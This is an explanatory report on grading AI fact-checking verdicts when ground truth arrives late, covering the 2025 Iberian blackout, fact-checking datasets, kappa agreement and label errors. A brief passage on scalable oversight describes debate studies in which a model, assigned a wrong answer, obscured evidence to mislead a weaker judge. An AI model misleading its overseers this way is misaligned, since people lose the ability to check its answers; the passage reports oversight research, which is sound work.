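# Evaluating AI verdicts on claims whose ground truth arrives only later

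## Why a verdict on news often cannot be graded when it is given

People now ask AI systems whether a piece of news is true, often within hours of the event and before anyone could know. The system's answer is a verdict, a judgement on a claim at a particular time, given as a category (such as "false" or "not enough evidence") or a probability. Evaluators grade verdicts by comparing them with gold labels, the answers that a dataset's makers recorded as correct. An arithmetic problem has a gold label from the start, but a news claim may not get one until months later, and many never do. Experts may also dispute the label, or the people who issued it may change it. A gold label can also be wrong about the ground truth, meaning what is in fact the case.

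### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. By about four that afternoon, a story was circulating that REN, the Portuguese grid operator, had blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon" in Spain, in which extreme temperature swings made high-voltage lines oscillate. The Italian news agency Adnkronos ran the story that day as *Blackout, Portuguese operator, ‘problem originated from a rare atmospheric phenomenon in Spain’* (2025). Reuters, CNN and the Guardian ran it too, according to *Iberian Peninsula blackout sparks spread of false theories online* (Jones, 2025), a fact-check that Euronews published the next day. By then REN had denied ever making the statement, and the big outlets were correcting their reports. Maldita.es (2025), a Spanish fact-checking organisation, linked the story's spread to an alert that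 Reuters later deleted.

REN's denial settled who had said what, but not why the lights had gone out. Other theories already blamed a cyberattack, a solar flare or too much solar power. One post on X blaming "an oversupply of solar" had drawn almost 100,000 views by 30 April. On 2 May, the German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2025) rated that post "Unproven" because nobody had yet established the cause.

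The evidence DW had that day was mixed. Solar plants were supplying around 60% of the power in the Spanish grid at the time, and a senior figure at Red Eléctrica, the grid's operator, thought it quite possible that solar plants had set off the chain of failures. But the grid lost about 15 gigawatts, which was too little for every solar plant to have dropped out at once. That would have removed at least 17 gigawatts of solar power on top of the 3.4 gigawatts from the nuclear plants, which also disconnected, for a total of at least 20.4.

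The Spanish government published its findings on 17 June 2025, and Red Eléctrica published its own the next day. Both traced the blackout to a surge in voltage, though they differed on details. An expert panel under ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, issued a factual report in October and its final report on 20 March 2026, 326 days after the blackout. ENTSO-E (2026) summarises the panel's conclusion that many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators disconnecting, led to fast voltage increases and a cascade of further disconnections. Science Feedback's *What caused Iberia's blackout?* (2025), a fact-check updated after each round of reports, calls the early claims about the cause premature and says that renewables played at most a very minor part.

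### Delayed, disputed and revised labels

The blackout produced three claims that were all hard to grade, each for a different reason.

The claim that an oversupply of solar power caused the blackout had a delayed label. Anyone who wanted to grade a verdict on it in May 2025 had to wait for an answer from people with the data and the mandate to find one. Even then, the answer was less clear-cut than a grader would like. The panel's full report lists the fixed settings that many renewable plants ran on among the factors that weakened voltage control, so a determined defender of the solar theory could still cite the report. But the panel's account rules out oversupply as the sole cause.

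Whether Red Eléctrica was to blame is disputed. Its head of operations argued in June 2025 that there would have been no blackout if conventional power plants had done their job of controlling voltage. The utilities that own such plants blame Red Eléctrica, and the final report did not change their position. In June 2026, three months after it appeared, the president of their association still faulted the operator for running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (power from large spinning turbines, which help to hold voltage steady), as Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reported. The oil and energy company Repsol has since sued Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy for 120 million euros while also holding Red Eléctrica responsible (Irigoyen, 2026, *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for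 120 million*). These parties all have money at stake, so their disagreement alone proves little. The Spanish regulator does see Red Eléctrica as responsible, but it has also opened cases against the same three utilities, as reported in El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Its gravest cases include one against Red Eléctrica's parent company and one against Iberdrola, and in early December 2026 it was still preparing the first penalties, for minor infringements. A court may eventually give a ruling that a dataset could record, but engineers could still disagree with it.

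The claim "REN blamed a rare atmospheric phenomenon" shows how a label can be revised. Someone labelling it at five o'clock on 28 April would have found the statement in several careful news outlets and marked it true, then had to change the label to false a day later. A label that will soon be revised is harder for a grader to notice than a delayed one, which is visibly missing, because it looks the same as a final label.

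A claim can also move between these conditions. Many delayed labels are disputed once they arrive, and a dispute that seemed settled can reopen and force a revision.

### A notation for claims, verdicts and labels

Three dates are enough to keep these cases apart.

- *c* is a claim, made on date *t*₁.
- *v* is a verdict on *c*, given on date *t*₂ from *E*(*t*₂), the evidence available by that date.
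- *g* is the gold label for *c*, assigned on date *t*₃ from *E*(*t*₃), the evidence available by then.

For the solar claim, *t*₁ is 30 April 2025 at the latest, *t*₂ is 2 May 2025 for DW's verdict, and *t*₃ is 20 March 2026 if the label rests on the panel's final report. The grader compares *v* with *g* rather than with the ground truth, which the grader can access only through *g*.

A label is delayed when *t*₃ is later than *t*₂, so there is no *g* to compare the verdict with on the day it is given. A label is disputed when two competent labellers, A and B, assign different labels, *g*ᴬ and *g*ᴮ, based on the same *E*(*t*₃). It is revised when a different label, *g*′, replaces the *g* assigned on *t*₃ at a later date, *t*₄. A verdict that matched *g* may not match *g*′.

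### Reasonable verdicts and correct ones

Because *E*(*t*₂) and *E*(*t*₃) differ, a verdict can be reasonable when given and still be wrong. Suppose a chatbot had answered on the afternoon of 28 April that REN was probably blaming the weather, citing Reuters, CNN and the Guardian. The answer would have been about as well supported as a same-day answer can be, but a grader using the corrected label would mark it wrong.

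A baseless verdict can also turn out to be correct. Suppose another chatbot had announced, an hour into the blackout, that a cyberattack was certainly not the cause. The next day Red Eléctrica dismissed a cyberattack, but the Spanish prime minister still refused to rule one out and Spain's high court was looking into possible sabotage, Jones reported. The chatbot would have had no grounds for its certainty, yet in June the government's investigators found no cyberattack.

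When two chatbots are graded against the final labels, one that guesses can, by luck, outscore one that reads the evidence carefully. Some of this luck averages out over thousands of claims, which is a decent reason not to worry about single cases. But it does not average out when the errors share a cause. If most early rumours turn out to be false, a system that calls every rumour false will score well without reading anything, and it will fail its users when a rumour is true.

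DW's "Unproven" was the right verdict to publish on the evidence available on 2 May, but a simple scoring script would count it as an error against the gold label of "false" from March 2026. Yet if graders accept every "not enough evidence" verdict, systems have an incentive to give no other answer. Evaluators have to decide whether to grade a verdict against the truth of the claim or against the evidence available that day, and many tests don't specify which.

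### Why this is a problem of oversight

A person in Lisbon who asked a chatbot that afternoon whether the weather had brought down the grid could not check the answer. A quick search would have misled them further by turning up well-known news outlets confirming the false story. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online and got misinformation back, both before and after it had published its own articles on them. A suspicious user could have found those articles once they were published, but would have had no such fact-check to find before then.

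Scalable oversight research studies how a weaker overseer (a person or a smaller model) can reliably supervise a stronger AI system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) both describe the field in roughly these terms. Much of the research concerns training, but once a system is in use, the overseer is often just a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

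The news reader is in the same position, but it is harder because in the usual experiments the experimenter has the answer even though the overseer lacks it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews studies in which a single model argues for an answer before a weaker judge. The researchers assigned the model the wrong answer half the time, which they could do only because they knew which answer was wrong. Many of the human judges' mistakes came from the model obscuring evidence that did exist. On 28 April 2025, the decisive evidence about the blackout was still unanalysed in the records of grid operators and power plants, so a more capable overseer would have done little better than an ordinary one.

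An evaluator in this position can wait for the outcome, use a proxy, or judge how the system reached its verdict. Waiting gives the firmest grade, but the developer may well have replaced the model by then. A proxy is something measurable now that stands in for the outcome, such as whether a second model agrees with the first, which *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) examines. Proxies are quick, but they can all fail at once, since a second model reading the same Reuters alert would have agreed with the first. Judging the process means checking which sources the system consulted, whether they supported its conclusion, and whether its confidence fitted their quality. This gives the careful chatbot credit, provided that someone can define careful work and see enough of it.

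### How long fact-checks take, and how many claims get one

For many news claims, grading a verdict means waiting for a professional fact-check. The best measurement of that wait is in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024). The study starts from 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated stories about the 2022 US midterm elections, which researchers had collected on Twitter (now X) as the stories spread. This makes it useful because most research starts from published fact-checks and so leaves out the claims that nobody checked. For each story, two authors separately searched Google for fact-checks and kept those that addressed the story directly and came from a source rated well for credibility and lack of bias.

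The researchers found fact-checks for 63 of the 135 stories, or 47%. For those 63, the median first check appeared four days after the story, and 32% took more than a week. The typical check came three days after the story had peaked, when 79% of the posts about it were already out.

For grading, it matters as much which stories were checked as how many. Fact-checkers covered all nine stories about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about people being kept from voting. Wack and colleagues attribute this to an understandable preference for claims that are easy to falsify. Anyone can recompute a vote count, but a voter's account of being turned away at a polling station is hard to confirm or refute from a desk. How fast a story spread made little difference to whether it was checked. A test built from fact-checks therefore favors claims that somebody could settle, and a system's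 score on it may be a poor guide to its performance on other claims.

The 47% could be too high or too low. The count would have left out any check that Google did not rank near the top. But the United States has more active fact-checking organisations than any other country, and they give a national election their full attention, so coverage may well be thinner elsewhere. The length of the delay also depends on when one starts counting. *Specious Sites* (2023) tracked stories across unreliable news websites and found that they circulated for one to two months on average before PolitiFact, Reuters or the Associated Press checked them, though often in only 3 to 15 articles.

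Four days is the time to a first fact-check, which may not settle the claim. DW's article on the solar claim also appeared four days after the blackout, and its verdict was that nobody knew yet.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Fact-checkers often duplicate each other's work. Wack and colleagues found 164 checks of the 63 stories that fact-checkers had covered, an average of about 2.6 per story. This duplication wastes fact-checkers' effort, but evaluators can use it to measure how often professionals reach the same label.

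The share of claims on which two raters agree is a poor measure of this, because they would agree on some claims by luck. If both call most things false, they will agree most of the time even if neither reads the claims. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of claims on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their own overall proportions of "true" and "false". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that.

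Take two invented fact-checkers, A and B, who each label the same 100 claims.

| | B: false | B: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: true | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 claims, so *p*ₒ = 0.80. Each says "false" 80% of the time, so by chance both would say "false" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the claims and both "true" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes *p*ₑ = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80.

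Kappa depends heavily on the mix of true and false claims. If each rater had labeled half the claims true and half false and still agreed on 80% of them, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are false, so their kappas can look low compared with their raw agreement, and it is risky to compare kappas across collections with different mixes.

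Kappa also measures only agreement. Two raters who both trusted Reuters when they labelled the REN story at five o'clock on 28 April would have agreed and been wrong.

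## How fact-checking datasets get their labels

Evaluators usually grade AI systems against a dataset of several thousand claims, each with one gold label, rather than directly against fact-check articles. Dataset makers derive the labels from articles, search results or encyclopedia pages in four main ways. The labels record different things depending on the method, and most of the methods drop some of the claims that are hardest to settle.

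### Claims written from Wikipedia

Dataset makers who write their own claims don't have to wait for labels. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) paid annotators to produce 185,445 claims for *FEVER*. Each annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each stated a single fact. The annotator then altered them by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping in a similar or dissimilar person or relation, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also selected the sentences that justified their choice.

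A FEVER label records what a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia supports. All the evidence existed before anyone wrote the claim, so annotators never had to wait for it. But the label can differ from what most people would call the truth, because the guidelines required annotators to ignore their own knowledge and be cautious. For example, "Shakira is Canadian" should be labeled "not enough info", even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships.

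Five annotators each labelled a sample of 7,506 claims, and their agreement was 0.684 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves and found four wrong labels. They had already excluded the 6.6% of claims that annotators flagged as too vague, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered."

The labels are fairly clean, but the wording of some claims reveals their label. FEVER's annotators often made a false claim by adding a "not". *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) cites a 2019 finding by Schuster and colleagues that negation correlated so strongly with the "refuted" label that a system reading only the claim did as well as one that also read the evidence.

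### Ratings copied from fact-checkers

Someone has to investigate a real claim before it can be labeled, and the easiest way to get a label is to copy the rating of a fact-checker who has already investigated it. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016, from the American site PolitiFact. The dataset, LIAR, keeps PolitiFact's six ratings, from "pants on fire" to "true".

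Even this copying took some interpretation. PolitiFact also rates whether politicians have changed their position on an issue, and Wang merged "full flop" into "false", "half flip" into "half true" and "no flip" into "true". A politician's complete change of position therefore appears in LIAR as a false statement. Wang later reread a sample of PolitiFact's reports and agreed with the rulings at a kappa of 0.82. That is high, but someone who has just read a reporter's argument for a ruling would probably accept it more readily than someone who investigated the claim from scratch.

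Labels are harder to compare when a dataset copies them from more than one source. *MultiFC* (Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues, 2019) contains claims from 26 English-language fact-checking sites, with 165 different labels. Some, like "misattributed" and "grass roots movement!", have no obvious place on a scale from false to true. Augenstein and colleagues left the labels as they were and had their model learn how the labels relate to each other. On PolitiFact's claims, their best model often confused neighbouring ratings such as "half true" and "mostly true".

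Many later users merged the labels into fewer classes, but in incompatible ways. *Experiments with truth using Machine Learning* (2024) sorts LIAR into three classes and counts everything from "barely true" upwards as true, which makes 72% of the statements true. Thibault, Peloquin-Skulski and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Datasets*, get 56% for the same dataset. *Fact Checking Beyond Training Set* (2024) applies a stricter rule to MultiFC, counting only the rating "True" as support and every other rating as a refutation. That rule turns "mostly true" into "refuted", and it would do the same to DW's "Unproven" rating for the solar theory of the Iberian blackout.

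### Labels rebuilt from evidence

A copied rating comes without a usable record of the evidence behind it. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, also started from fact-check articles, by 50 organisations, but had annotators work their way back to a verdict:

1. An annotator extracts the central claims from an article and adds the context a reader would need. "We have 21 million unemployed", for instance, needs a country and a date.
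2. A second annotator, who can also read the article, breaks the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answers them from web sources. The article itself does not count as a source, and the search tool shows only pages from before the claim. This annotator then gives a provisional verdict, which may differ from the fact-checker's.
3. A third annotator sees the claim with its questions and answers, but not the article, and gives a verdict with a written justification.
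4. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. If the new verdicts also differ, the claim is discarded.

The possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last covers sources that disagree and claims that are technically true but leave out something important.

The third annotator tests whether the recorded evidence is enough to reach the verdict. If this annotator, who has seen nothing else, reaches a different verdict, either the evidence has a gap or the second annotator relied on something unrecorded. About 27% of the claims in the finished dataset needed the repeat. Like any check based on agreement, the procedure cannot catch evidence that is wrong.

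### Two kappas for the same labels

To see how reproducible the labels are, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second set of annotators redo the questions, answers and verdicts for 100 claims. They report agreement of 0.619 using one version of kappa and 0.503 using another. The figures come from the same 100 pairs of labels and differ only because the two versions correct for different amounts of chance agreement.

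The higher figure is a free-marginal kappa. It assumes that a rater choosing at random would pick each label equally often, so with four labels two such raters would agree a quarter of the time. Working backwards gives the raw agreement:

0.619 = (*p*ₒ − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), so *p*ₒ = 0.25 + 0.619 × 0.75 ≈ 0.71

Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from how often raters used each label. About 58% of AVeriTeC's claims are refuted, 27% are supported, 8% lack evidence and 7% have conflicting evidence. Two raters who drew labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.58² + 0.27² + 0.08² + 0.07² ≈ 0.42 of the claims. The observed agreement was 0.71, so kappa is (0.71 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.50, which matches the reported figure.

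Schlichtkrull and colleagues prefer the free-marginal version because the dataset is unbalanced, and the annotators did indeed have no quota of refuted claims to fill. But an annotator who knows that most fact-checked claims are false could often match the others by leaning towards "refuted", and only Fleiss' kappa corrects for those matches. Fleiss' kappa is also the version to compare with FEVER's 0.684, although FEVER has three labels and a different mix of them.

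The raw agreement is more useful to a grader than either kappa. Roughly 29 of the 100 claims got a different label the second time, even though both sets of annotators could read the same professional fact-check and all of these claims had already passed the mismatch test. A system that matched AVeriTeC's labels 75% of the time would be agreeing with them slightly more often than a second team of people did. (With only 100 claims, the margin of error on the 71% is about nine points either way.)

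### Ratings converted by language models

Human annotation is too slow for a dataset that has to keep up with the news. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, add new claims every quarter, so that the newest ones are too recent for a model to have met them in training, and they have automated every step. The dataset has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, many with images or videos, and new claims pass through seven stages:

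1. The pipeline collects fact-checks that carry ClaimReview data, a standard format in which fact-checkers publish a claim and its rating for other software to read. It found about 398,000.
2. It keeps those by members of two professional fact-checking networks.
3. It downloads the full articles.
4. It looks for the post in which the claim first appeared, and drops the fact-check if it cannot retrieve one.
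5. Language models rewrite the claim as a statement that makes sense alone.
6. Four language models convert the article's verdict into scores.
7. Language models write corrected versions of false claims, so that half the dataset is true.

The sixth stage produces the label. Each model reads the fact-check and scores up to four properties of the claim: whether any image or video is authentic, whether it appears in its proper context, whether the text is true, and whether the claim leaves out something crucial. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for complete uncertainty, and the pipeline averages the four models' scores for each property. The overall label, which Rothermel and colleagues call integrity, depends on the lowest average among the last three properties. The claim is "intact" if that average is above 1/3 and "compromised" if it is below −1/3. Anything in between counts as not enough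 information.

Averaging the models' scores can hide disagreement. If two models score a claim 1 and two score it −1, the average is 0, the same as when all four give it 0, the score for claims whose truth nobody knows. Rothermel and colleagues therefore drop claims on which the models' scores differ by more than 1.

They also compared the labels for 204 claims with those of human evaluators, and the two matched 97.5% of the time when sorted into three categories. The evaluators read the same fact-check articles as the models, so this is good evidence that the models understood the articles, but it doesn't show whether the fact-checkers were right.

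### What the pipelines leave out

| Dataset | What a label records | What the makers removed | Share labelled "not enough evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | What Wikipedia supported in June 2017 | Vague claims | 33% of the test set, by design |
| LIAR | PolitiFact's rating | Nothing for disagreement | No such label |
| MultiFC | The rating of whichever site checked the claim | Claims with labels that occur fewer than five times | Depends on the site |
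| AVeriTeC | A verdict that two annotators reached from the same evidence | Speculative claims, claims that depend on images or video, and claims with two mismatches | 8% |
| VeriTaS | Four models' reading of a fact-check | Claims with no retrievable original post, and claims on which the models differ widely | 0.4% |

Discarding claims on which labellers disagree removes labels that a second person could not reproduce, which would be a poor standard for grading anyone. But labellers can disagree either because one of them was careless or because the evidence supports two readings, and the filter removes both kinds of claim. The finished dataset is therefore missing many of the disputed claims needed to test how an AI system handles disputes.

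AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence only partly makes up for this. A claim gets that label only if both annotators choose it, so the dataset leaves out disputes that only one of them sees as a conflict. An example is the claim that Red Eléctrica was to blame for the blackout. If one annotator found the Spanish regulator's view decisive and another gave equal weight to the operator's defence, the claim would go to a second pair of annotators and might well be dropped. AVeriTeC also drops unverifiable statements about future events, whose truth can only become known later.

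Augenstein and colleagues found 202 duplicate claims in MultiFC, 69 of them with different labels, and put them all in the training data so that no model would have an unfair advantage in the test. They judged most of these conflicts to be minor, such as "not true" against "mostly false", but the test set used to score models contains no claim that they knew to have two labels.

The disagreement filter in VeriTaS removed only 318 original claims, or 0.9%, and about 10% of the corrected ones. The four models all read the same article, which usually gives one clear verdict, so they had little reason to disagree. They would not have seen a different rating from another fact-checker. Only 94 of the 25,000 released claims count as uncertain, and the filter removed too few claims to explain that. The more likely reasons are that fact-checkers mostly publish checks of claims they can settle and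 that the dataset's makers filled half of it with claims written to be true.

### Why so few checked claims are true

Fact-checkers choose claims that might mislead people, so datasets built from their work reflect that selection. The largest English collection for measuring this selection is Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues' *FACTors* (2025), with 118,112 fact-checked claims from 39 organisations. To make the verdicts comparable, Altuncu and colleagues sorted them into six ratings. They matched 68 short verdicts to ratings by hand, which covered 72,309 claims, and trained a model to rate the other 45,803. The model was right about 85% of the time on held-out examples, so several thousand of its ratings are probably wrong.

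In *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) found that 8% of the verdicts in this collection were "true", or 11% with "mostly true" included. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. When Wack and Warren left out verdicts that were sorted inconsistently in the dataset, they got 7.6%, so the inconsistency has little effect on this result.

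Wisconsin Watch is the exception. It answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 74% of its checks in the collection came out true. That suggests the shortage of true verdicts has a lot to do with who picks the claims. Wack and Warren found something similar on X, where users ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Of the posts Grok called either true or false, it called 51% true. Grok makes mistakes, but it would have to make a great many to account for the gap between 51% and 8%.

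In the VeriTaS pipeline, only about 0.3% of fact-checks yielded an intact claim. If the dataset had kept that mix, a system that called every claim false would have scored about 99.7%. With half the claims true, the same system scores about 50%, which reflects its ability much better.

Balancing can also change which system comes out ahead. Rothermel and colleagues use mean squared error, the average squared gap between a system's score and the label, so lower is better. Answering −1 when the label is 1 costs 4 points, and answering 0 costs 1. They tested models on claims from early 2026 without letting them search the web:

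| | Error on compromised claims | Error on intact claims | Error on the balanced set | Error if 0.3% of claims were intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.049 | 1.210 | 0.636 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.337 | 0.572 | 0.453 | 0.34 |

The last column shows the published errors reweighted to the mix of true and false claims that fact-checkers produce. Claude is clearly better on the balanced set, while Gemini, which strongly tended to call claims false, looks almost perfect on the fact-checkers' mix. An accuracy figure for a fact-checking system therefore means little without the share of true claims in the test. Judging by Grok's 51%, the balanced set is probably closer to real use for a chatbot that answers the public.

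But the true half of VeriTaS is an odd sample. Rothermel and colleagues had only 147 original intact claims, so nearly all of the 12,453 intact claims in the release are corrections that a language model wrote from a fact-check. For the blackout, such a correction might read "REN denied blaming the power cut on a rare atmospheric phenomenon", which is true but is not a rumour that anyone had to judge.

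Corrections might also have a recognisable style that gives the answer away. Rothermel and colleagues tested for this and found that GPT-5.2 did somewhat better on corrected claims than on original intact ones (an error of 0.460 against 0.577), while Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both. These results show no sign of a large stylistic giveaway. The dataset still has too few true stories that sounded false when they broke.

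### Errors in the labels that remain

Some labels are wrong even after this filtering. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) audited 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks in which a system reads a document and decides whether it supports a statement. This is easier than checking news because the system is given the evidence.

Checking every label by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers used language models to find suspicious ones. Four models judged every example, and the researchers kept the 40% on which at least one model disagreed with the label. Three other models then judged the reasoning behind those answers, and an example stayed in only if all three approved. Two researchers read each of the remaining 344 examples. They concluded that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of the full set) and that another 159 examples were ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68,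 the models were wrong.

The real rate of bad labels is probably higher, because nobody rechecked an example if all four models made the same mistake as the original annotator. Seo and colleagues had also begun by removing statements that a model judged impossible to verify as written, about 42% of the examples. It was also hard to separate "wrong" from "ambiguous", as the two readers agreed on only 52% of cases in the first round.

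Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the systems. MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Part of this change may have come from using general-purpose language models to choose which labels to question, since this could favour systems that reason like them. Seo and colleagues left the four models that did this screening out of the ranking for this reason, but most of the remaining models are general-purpose too.

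Thibault and colleagues gave GPT-4 a search tool and had two annotators assess answers that counted as errors under the labels, 100 from FEVER and 100 from LIAR-New, a more recent set of PolitiFact claims. The annotators agreed that the model's reasoning was valid in 38 of the FEVER cases and 55 of the LIAR-New cases. GPT-4's objection to the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place" was that Vietnam is not just a place but a country. In a LIAR-New case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came with a fake video, but the text in the dataset did not mention the video and was true by itself.

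Valid reasoning does not prove that a label is wrong, and the annotators' initial agreement was only 60%. But when a strong system disagrees with a gold label, often the label is wrong or the claim is badly worded. As systems make fewer real errors, bad labels account for a larger share of the errors that graders count. If 7% of the labels in a test are wrong, a system that is always right will score 93%, and a two-point difference between the leading systems may be only noise.

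### Two meanings of "not enough evidence"

A label of "not enough evidence" may mean that nobody found enough evidence or that not enough exists yet. A better search would have changed the label if *E*(*t*), the evidence available on date *t*, contained something that settles the claim, but otherwise no search could have helped.

FEVER deliberately limits the search for evidence to Wikipedia, so its "not enough info" label means that Wikipedia does not settle the claim, although a newspaper or a phone call might. AVeriTeC's annotators could search the web, so their corresponding label might mean either that the search did not find the evidence or that the evidence did not exist yet. DW's "Unproven" clearly meant that the evidence did not exist yet.

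Suppose a system answers "false" and the gold label is "not enough evidence". A script that compares labels counts this as an error, whatever the reason for the label. If the labeller missed evidence that existed, the system may have searched better, and a grader should check its sources before marking it down. If there was no evidence to find, the system was guessing, even if the guess later turned out to be right.

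The two kinds of label also become outdated in different ways. Any "Unproven" label on the solar claim became outdated when ENTSO-E's panel published its final report in March 2026, whereas a label that reflects a poor search stays wrong until somebody happens to search again.

To keep them apart, a dataset maker would need to record the reference time (the date as of which the claim is judged), where the annotator searched, and whether anything was still pending, such as an official inquiry. Most do not record even the reference time. Thibault and colleagues wanted to test whether the date alone could predict the labels in their 36 datasets of claims, but could use actual dates for only six.

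## How often professional fact-checkers disagree, and about what

Most gold labels for news claims come from professional fact-checkers, directly or after some conversion, so it matters whether a second professional would have given the same label. One comparison of two fact-checking sites found only one real contradiction among 749 claims that both had apparently rated. In another study, three professionals researched the same 207 articles, and all three chose the same category for only half of them. Much of the difference between these results comes from what each study counted as a disagreement.

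### Two rating scales for the same politicians

PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker often examine the same American politicians. The Fact Checker gives false or misleading statements one to four "Pinocchios" and true ones a "Geppetto checkmark", while PolitiFact uses six ratings from "true" to "pants on fire".

Chloe Lim, a political scientist at Stanford, compared how PolitiFact and the Fact Checker rated candidates' statements before the 2016 election. In the abstract of a 2017 draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and called it much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. The journalism institute Poynter (2017) reported that the draft used 1,135 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 240 from the Fact Checker, and that both had covered 71 of the same statements. Lim's 2018 study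 used somewhat larger collections with 77 shared statements, according to Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*. They add that the two sites agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods and less often on statements in between.

The draft's most quoted finding was that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings. Lim got this number by converting both scales to five points and splitting each into true and false. "Half true" and Two Pinocchios counted as true, while "mostly false" and Three Pinocchios counted as false. Poynter recounted and found 15 statements that the sites had rated on different sides of the split, but none that one site had rated fully true and the other fully false. In seven of the 15, the two ratings were adjacent on the five-point scale. The other eight were at least two steps apart, so the position of the split cannot explain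 those disagreements.

Both fact-checkers objected to how Lim matched the scales. Glenn Kessler of the Post said the line between Two and Three Pinocchios was fuzzy. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, thought Two Pinocchios could correspond to either "half true" or "mostly false". If Holan is right, no fixed conversion between the scales is correct, and some of the measured disagreement comes from the conversion. Dataset makers who merge ratings from several sites rely on the same kind of conversion, so the objection applies to their labels too.

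Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, avoided the problem by treating every degree of inaccuracy as the same. In studies of political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, published in 2015 and 2016, Amazeen found much higher consistency. Measured this way, fact-checkers disagree only if one finds a claim accurate and another finds something wrong with it. This is a reasonable test of whether they contradict each other, but it doesn't show whether they agree on when to use a label like "half true".

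Marietta, Barker and Bowser, in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), looked at whole disputes instead of matched statements: whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has, and what the national debt will lead to. According to a summary by Lee and colleagues, PolitiFact, the Fact Checker and FactCheck.org agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. The disagreement about the debt isn't surprising, because the consequences of a debt lie partly in the future.

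### What a database of false statements can show

The Fact Checker also compiled a database of 30,573 false or misleading statements that Donald Trump made during his first term. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (2023), Markowitz, Levine and colleagues searched it for 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse, and found 77.4% of them. This overlap is far higher than in Lim's data because the Post was trying to catalogue everything false that Trump said. When the researchers looked elsewhere for 100 of PolitiFact's checks, they found that Snopes had covered only 8 and FactCheck.org 21.

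Markowitz and colleagues then compared how severely the two sites had rated 109 of the statements. The correlation was 0.45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The sites agreed almost completely on statements that PolitiFact had rated "pants on fire", but the Post had given Pinocchios almost at random to those PolitiFact had rated "half true". For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State after failing to build a golf course there. The correlation would probably have been higher if the comparison had included true statements, since fact-checkers can agree more easily on whether a statement is a lie than on how bad a lie it is.

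Markowitz and colleagues also conclude that the sites agreed almost completely on whether a statement was true or false. The Post's database is weak evidence for this, because it contains only statements that the Post had given at least two Pinocchios. Every match was therefore a statement that both sites had faulted. Any statement that the Post had checked and found true would have been missing from the database, and the researchers would have counted it as unchecked. They did search for the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true" and found only one, but they looked for identical wording and could have missed others.

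The comparison with Snopes and FactCheck.org is better evidence, since those sites could have rated a statement true. They never contradicted PolitiFact on the 21 statements they had in common with it, but that is too few to rule out a conflict on one claim in ten.

### Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 claims

The largest comparison is by Lee and colleagues, who collected every fact-check that Snopes (11,639) and PolitiFact (10,710) published between January 2016 and August 2022. They used software to pair claims that shared enough distinctive words, and it found a PolitiFact match for 749 of Snopes's claims, or 6.4%.

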